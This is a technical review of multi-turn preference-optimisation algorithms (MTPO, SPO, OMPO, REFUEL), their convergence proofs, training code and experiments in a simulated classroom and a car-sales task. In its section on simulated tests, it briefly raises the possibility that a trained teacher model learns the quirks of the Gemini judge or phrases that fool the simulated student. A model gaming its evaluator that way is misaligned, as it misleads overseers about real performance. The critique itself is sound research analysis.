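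In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) looked for the Nash policy without a KL penalty. They proved that when preferences depend only on how a trajectory ends, each player can find this policy by independently running a known type of algorithm for problems where the reward changes from round to round. MTPO's proof uses the same method, with the chance of beating the current policy as the changing reward. Wang, Liu and Jin's analysis also covers learning how the environment responds, whereas MTPO's theorem assumes exact scores.

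*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, January 2024) introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) four months before MTPO. SPO rewards each trajectory by how well it does against the current policy, computes a Q-function at every step from that reward, and reweights actions exponentially in favour of those with higher Q-values. This update is close to MTPO's, but has no pull towards a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models.

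Swamy and colleagues proved that after $T$ updates, the average of SPO's policies loses to any opponent by at most $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and preferences run from −1 to 1. This bound is also useless at language-model scale. With 10 turns of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it is about 7.7 after 50,000 updates, although no policy can lose by more than 1. In a footnote, they suggest a different update that would make the latest policy converge, but they don't work it out.

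MTPO's theorem adds to these results by showing that the latest policy converges to the regularized Nash policy in conversations of several turns. This matters in practice because developers deploy one model and nearly always train it with a KL penalty.

### Faster rates

In February 2025, Wu and colleagues proved a faster convergence rate for Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO). Ordinary mirror descent updates against the opponent's latest policy. OMPO counts the latest preferences twice and subtracts the previous ones, which is in effect a prediction that the opponent's policy will keep moving in the same direction. This reduces the cycling that self-play can cause. If $\epsilon$ is the most that any opponent can gain, OMPO needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Wu and colleagues give $1/\epsilon^2$ for the earlier algorithms, including MTPO. Halving $\epsilon$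 therefore takes twice as many updates with OMPO and four times as many with the others.

The figure for MTPO follows from its theorem. Win rates differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so an error of $\epsilon$ requires a divergence of about $2\epsilon^2$, and the bound on divergence falls in proportion to $1/t$. But the algorithms solve different games:

| Algorithm | Preferences compare | KL penalty in the game | Policy covered by the proof | Updates for error $\epsilon$ |
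|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | whole trajectories | no | average | order $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MTPO | finished conversations | yes | latest | order $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| OMPO | every turn | no | average | order $1/\epsilon$ |

MTPO's $\epsilon$ measures the error in the regularized game. Chen and colleagues point out that a KL penalty biases the result when we judge it by plain preferences. A smaller $\alpha$ could reduce this bias, but MTPO's bound contains $1/\alpha^2$. If $\alpha$ shrank in proportion to $\epsilon$, the theorem would require on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ updates.

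Wu and colleagues also tested OMPO, but not MTPO, on ten random gridworlds, small artificial environments with up to 100 states, where a computer can calculate every score exactly. OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO, their own version without the optimistic step, needed 2,000. The test supports the optimistic step, but results from such small environments are weak evidence about language models, where errors in the scores may matter more than the number of updates.

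For single replies, newer work suggests that the slow $1/t$ rate comes from the shrinking learning rate and the method of proof rather than from the update itself. Nan and colleagues analysed an exact update of the same form as MTPO's, but with a small constant learning rate $\eta$. They proved that each step multiplies the divergence from the Nash policy by at most $1-\alpha\eta$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the learning rate can be about 0.04, so a divergence of 50 falls to 0.01 within about 21,000 steps. The Nash-MD bound guarantees this only after 8 million steps.

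*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proved a similar rate for a related algorithm, improving on earlier work such as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The rate depends on how far the preferences are from a simple difference of scores. For the cycle in which each reply beats the next 70% of the time, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the upper bound on the distance shrinks by a fifth at each step, and it shrinks faster when preferences are less cyclic. Neither result covers conversations.

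### From the proof to the training code

At each training step, the code runs two conversations from each prompt in a batch, and a preference model compares them. A separate network called the critic reads the conversation so far and predicts its value $V$. The difference between how a reply turned out and what the critic predicted is the estimated advantage $\hat A$. Training minimises

$$-\hat A(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)[x]$$

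where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Replies that turned out better than expected become more likely, and worse ones become less likely.

The theorem requires the exact score of every possible reply at every point, against every conversation the opponent might produce. The code compares each conversation with a single conversation sampled from the opponent. In the ask-or-answer example, the good conversation beats the reference policy 74.5% of the time on average, but one comparison would return 50%, 90% or 95%, depending on the opposing conversation. SPO reduces this noise by comparing each trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. As Swamy and colleagues note, the queue doesn't work when tasks start from different prompts.

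The critic gives one value per turn, although RLHF systems often use one per token. Shani and colleagues justify this with their analysis, which treats a whole turn as a single action. Every token in a reply then shares the same advantage, so if a good reply contains a bad sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. They leave combining per-turn and per-token values to future research.

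The MTPO experiments use a preference model that is trained in advance on a fixed dataset and not updated afterwards, like the Nash-MD experiments by Munos and colleagues. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore find the Nash policy for the preferences the preference model predicts, which may differ from people's actual preferences, especially for conversations unlike those in the dataset.

The code also leaves out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Shani and colleagues do this for simplicity and speed, and argue that the penalty for leaving the reference policy already provides stability, though they expect the missing term would help. Koriyama and Liang's results suggest that the reference penalty isn't always enough. They know of no way to guarantee such fast convergence in general without the term, but they prove that an algorithm can drop it when preferences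 are close enough to a difference of scores. At $\alpha = 0.01$, "close enough" means within one percentage point. In the 70% cycle with an even reference policy and $\alpha = 0.1$, solving each update fully without the term makes the policy spiral away from the equilibrium. However, training changes the network only slightly at each step, which limits how far the policy can jump and may provide much of the stability that the missing term would.

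In the theory of MTPO-τ, the mixture policy gives the reference a weight of $2/(t+2)$ at step $t$, which shrinks towards zero. The code uses a constant weight, which Shani and colleagues set to 0.0375 after trying four values. The theoretical weight falls below this after about 50 steps. With a constant weight, the policy keeps training against a blend of itself and the reference, so it generally doesn't settle exactly at the Nash policy.

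The code also rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size but doesn't rescale the KL penalty in the same way, so its $\alpha$ isn't equivalent to the $\alpha$ in the theorem. If the advantages typically vary by 0.1, rescaling makes them ten times larger. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 then has the same effect on the update as 0.001 would without rescaling.

MTPO doesn't need a reward model, but it does need a learned preference model, a critic and a constant supply of new conversations with a real or simulated user. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, needs none of these because it trains the policy directly on recorded pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. DPO takes much less computation, but it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and Swamy and colleagues prove that its best policy can differ from the Nash policy when preferences are cyclic. Recorded conversations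 also lack users' responses to the new replies that the model learns to give during training.

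## What the experiments found

In both of their test environments, Shani and colleagues used a language model as the user. Automated judgments also replaced human ratings.

### A simulated classroom

In the first environment, Education Dialogue, the model being trained plays a teacher who must explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The student prefers to learn in a certain way, such as through lectures or hands-on activities, and may become rude, anxious or disengaged if the lesson takes another form. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start, so asking an early question or changing approach can improve the rest of the lesson.

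Google Research's *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 conversations for training and 7,234 for testing. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote them, producing both speakers' lines at once. Shani and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, an older and much smaller language model, to play each role, using versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

Next, Shani and colleagues sampled pairs of conversations between the T5 teacher and the T5 student, and Gemini Ultra picked the better one in each pair. They told it to favor clear, enthusiastic teaching and a student who feels free to ask questions. In one example, a student who likes discussion meets a teacher who prefers to lecture. Gemini chose a conversation in which the teacher agrees to try a discussion over one in which the teacher refuses and blames the student. They used Gemini's choices to train both MTPO's preference model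 and the reward model for multi-turn RLHF.

They also trained teachers on turn-level preferences, to test whether judging whole conversations helps. For these baselines they collected two candidate replies at each turn and labelled them in two ways:

- **Single-turn-reward:** Gemini reads the conversation so far and predicts which reply will lead to a better interaction.
- **Single-turn-value:** The T5 models continue the conversation from each reply to the end, and Gemini compares the two finished conversations.

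The single-turn-value labels reflect actual outcomes, but only for the teacher as it behaved when the labels were made. Shani and colleagues trained two teachers on each set of labels, one with RLHF and one with Nash-MD.

### Results in Education Dialogue

For their widest comparison, Shani and colleagues used Flan-T5 XL as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model whose judgments correlated with Gemini's. They trained with each method three times, compared every run with every run of the other methods, and evaluated on 1,600 conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each teacher won. The starting teacher is the T5 model before training on preferences.

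| Teacher | Against the starting teacher | Against multi-turn RLHF | Against MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, single-turn-reward | 83.6 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| RLHF, single-turn-value | 80.3 | 40.8 | 36.6 |
| Nash-MD, single-turn-reward | 65.3 | 32.8 | 24.2 |
| Nash-MD, single-turn-value | 67.6 | 45.0 | 27.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | – | 41.2 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 58.8 | – |

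All three multi-turn methods beat all four single-turn baselines, and both versions of MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF. Some of the margins are small compared with the differences between training runs. MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF 56.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across pairs of runs. With three runs per method, this is weak evidence that plain MTPO is better. The evidence for MTPO-τ is stronger, since it beat multi-turn RLHF 58.8% of the time with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. MTPO-τ also beat MTPO 56.1% of the time.

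Comparing methods only by their win rates against the starting teacher can rank them in the wrong order. RLHF with single-turn-reward labels beat the starting teacher more often than multi-turn RLHF did, but it lost to multi-turn RLHF about 60% of the time.

Shani and colleagues then tested the main candidates with Gemini Ultra as the judge, using 1,000 conversations per comparison. Here "single-turn RLHF" means the version with single-turn-reward labels.

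| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO-τ beats single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |

The paper reports 95.1% for this comparison and 6.9% for the reverse, but the two should add up to 100%. One is probably a misprint. Whichever figure is correct, MTPO-τ wins at least 93% of the time.

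With the smaller model, most of the improvement came from replacing the fixed reward with preferences, and judging whole conversations added little. The 54.8% win rate is too far from 50% to be sampling noise alone, but another training run could easily change it. In the Flan-T5 comparison, results for the same pairing had a standard deviation of six points between runs. With the larger model, both changes helped a lot, perhaps partly because single-turn RLHF did poorly at that size. It beat the teacher it started from 70.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% at the smaller size. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Shani and colleagues don't report how much the Gemini results varied between runs.

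### Possible explanations

Shani and colleagues offer several conjectures about why the single-turn baselines were weak. One is that the labels are inaccurate because it is hard to judge how a single reply affects the whole conversation. The results give this only limited support. Single-turn-value labels don't require Gemini to predict anything, but RLHF trained on them won just 48.5% of comparisons with RLHF trained on single-turn-reward labels. However, sampled continuations are noisy, and that noise may have cancelled out the benefit of seeing the outcome.

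The other conjectures repeat the general objections to turn-level labels, that the labels go out of date as the teacher changes and can't show that a different opening would have been better.

Nash-MD, a preference-based method, did worse than reward-based RLHF on the same turn-level labels, winning 37.2% of comparisons with single-turn-reward labels and 43.2% with single-turn-value labels. Munos and colleagues had reported the reverse for summarisation. Shani and colleagues think that Nash-MD fully optimises an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stays closer to the starting teacher and so does less damage. They don't report how far each policy moved from the teacher, which would have tested this explanation.

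The paper attributes MTPO-τ's advantage over MTPO to greater variety in the sampled conversations. As the current policy becomes more predictable, two conversations sampled from it look alike, and the model learns little from comparing them. MTPO-τ increases the variety by mixing the reference policy into the current one.

Tuning may also have contributed. Shani and colleagues tried six values of the regularization coefficient $\alpha$ for every method, and four values of the mixing weight τ for the preference-based methods. One of those four weights was zero, which is plain MTPO, so MTPO-τ had 18 possible settings, while MTPO and multi-turn RLHF had six each. The Gemini tests included only MTPO-τ, so the largest reported gains came from the method with the most tuning.

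The MTPO methods also generated two conversations per prompt and made two updates, while multi-turn RLHF generated one and made one. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, with a batch size of 16. If that number counts prompts, the MTPO methods learned from twice as many conversations. The best $\alpha$ was lower for MTPO-τ (0.0025) than for multi-turn RLHF (0.01). These values are roughly comparable because the code rescales advantages for every method, so the lower $\alpha$ probably left MTPO-τ freer to move away from the reference policy. Win rates don't include the KL penalty, so we can't tell whether MTPO-τ would still win at an equal distance from the reference.

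### Selling cars

The second environment, Car Dealer, comes from LMRL-Gym, a collection of language tasks for reinforcement learning. A 770-million-parameter T5 model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for the highest possible price. Another model extracts the sale price from the finished conversation, and that price is the reward. Shani and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn pairs of prices into preferences, so a single score fully explains the preferences in this environment.

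The experiments covered two situations, with five runs of each method. In one, the algorithms used the true price or preferences calculated from it. In the other, they used a reward model or preference model trained on sample comparisons.

| Feedback | Method | Average sale price (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Reinforcement learning on the price | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| Exact | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
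| Learned model | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| Learned model | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

With exact feedback, MTPO's average price was about 2% lower than that of reinforcement learning with rewards, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. "Nearly the same performance" would therefore be more accurate than the abstract's claim that MTPO recovers "the same performance". We might expect a small shortfall even from perfect training, because MTPO trains the model to win comparisons, not to raise the average price.

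The larger difference is between the methods that used learned models. Shani and colleagues call MTPO's reward "slightly higher", but at 58.6 it is about 10% more than 53.2. They suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, perhaps because it depends less on which policy supplied the data. Oddly, MTPO did better with a learned preference model than with exact preferences. The learned model can't contain more information about prices than the formula that produced its training data, so the difference probably comes from some detail of training.

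The Car Dealer results also complicate the explanation for MTPO's success in Education Dialogue. Shani and colleagues expected MTPO to beat multi-turn RLHF there because no hidden reward determines Gemini's preferences. But MTPO also won clearly in Car Dealer, where a hidden reward does determine the preferences, when both methods used learned models. Shani and colleagues didn't measure how often Gemini's preferences form cycles. MTPO may therefore have won in Education Dialogue for another reason, such as having a more accurate model of the judge.

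### What a simulated test leaves out

No person rated any of the conversations. Shani and colleagues argue that human ratings would be irrelevant because the goal in Education Dialogue is to satisfy Gemini's preferences. That is reasonable for testing whether the algorithm optimises the preferences it receives, but without human ratings we don't know whether students or teachers would prefer the result.

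Gemini wrote the original conversations, labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparison, so a teacher that had learned Gemini's quirks could score as well as one that taught well. Gemini's instructions don't mention factual accuracy, and in one of the paper's example conversations the teacher wrongly lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War.

The simulated student is another weak point. It is a small model trained on Gemini's conversations, and it doesn't change while the teacher learns. The teacher could learn phrases that reliably make the simulated student say it understands but might do nothing for a real student.

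Shani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that their models were small and their environments artificial. They published the conversations and prompts, but not the training code.

### REFUEL: whole-conversation training without a critic

Two later projects tested related ideas on larger models, but neither ran MTPO. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced REFUEL, which trains on whole conversations but doesn't need a critic.

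The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two alternative replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores both finished conversations. On average, the difference between the scores equals the difference between the two replies' Q-values. Training then adjusts the policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\,|\,x_h)}{\pi_t(y\,|\,x_h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\,|\,x_h)}{\pi_t(y'\,|\,x_h)}\right)\approx r(x_{H+1})-r(x'_{H+1})$$

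If the conversation after $y$ scores 0.5 higher than the one after $y'$ and $\eta$ is 1, the update is meant to multiply the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Because REFUEL uses a fixed reward, it tests whether training on whole conversations helps, but not whether aiming for a Nash policy does.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' conversations with those of the model before this training. Four of their methods use the same kind of update but differ in where the earlier part of each conversation comes from and in whether training covers every turn or only the last. The table shows their win rates, averaged over the five turns.

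| Source of the earlier turns | Train the last turn only | Train every turn for the final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The current policy's conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about 2.5 points. This fits the argument that training should use conversations produced by the current model and credit early replies for later results. REFUEL tied with the best last-turn method at the first turn and led at each of the other four. The differences are small for a test of 500 conversations, where a single win rate has a margin of error of about four points. All the figures are win rates against the starting model, the kind of measure that ranked two methods in the wrong order in Education Dialogue.

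In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't depend on the model's replies. On one of these datasets, UltraInteract, the model trained on every turn of recorded conversations won only 34.4% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on only the last turn won 70.4% and the one trained with REFUEL won 79.6%. On the other dataset, which Anthropic had collected, the same three methods gave much closer results of 78.6%, 79.6% and 82.8%. Optimising for the final outcome can therefore make a model worse when the current policy didn't generate the earlier turns.

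Gao and colleagues say the method that did so badly is similar to one of Shani and colleagues' baselines. They didn't run methods with a critic, such as MTPO, because the extra network needs too much memory and computation. Their results therefore show that REFUEL needs less memory and computation than MTPO, but not whether it performs as well.

### MPO and OMPO: preferences at every turn

Wu and colleagues instead tested feedback that gives a preference at every turn. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with MPO and OMPO for three rounds, using a small model called PairRM as the judge. They evaluated the trained model on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4o mini rating each round of a conversation from 1 to 10.

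The untrained model averaged 6.22. After three rounds, SPPO, a self-play method designed for single replies, reached 6.58, while MPO reached 6.73 and OMPO 6.78. SPPO is not the SPO algorithm of Swamy and colleagues. Wu and colleagues ran SPPO on preferences between finished conversations, so it is the method in their experiment closest to MTPO. MPO uses a similar training loss but compares replies at each turn, and in practice the comparison covered only the current turn.

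On these numbers, turn-level feedback did slightly better than conversation-level feedback, which seems to contradict the results from Education Dialogue. The benchmark scores each round separately, so it favours a method that improves each reply separately and may miss the benefit of a reply that helps later in the conversation. This difference in measurement can't fully explain the contradiction, however, because looking ahead also gave Wu and colleagues no lasting advantage when they measured win rates against the starting model.

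The two interactivity categories in MT-Bench-101 come closest to testing the argument that MTPO helps models learn to ask clarifying questions. Step-DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of replies at each turn, scored highest in both, at 6.39 and 6.26, ahead of MPO and OMPO. The final OMPO model scored 6.19 and 5.95. In theory OMPO converges faster than MPO, but its overall score was only 0.04 points higher on a ten-point scale.

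Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on school and competition mathematics, treating each step of a solution as a turn. Answers are right or wrong, so the final score doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences. OMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 70.5% to 72.8%, and MPO raised it to 72.6%. Step-DPO reached 71.8% with the same judge, and 72.6% when GPT-4 located the first mistake in each faulty solution. No user responds between steps in these problems, so the model never faces the uncertainty that makes a clarifying question useful.
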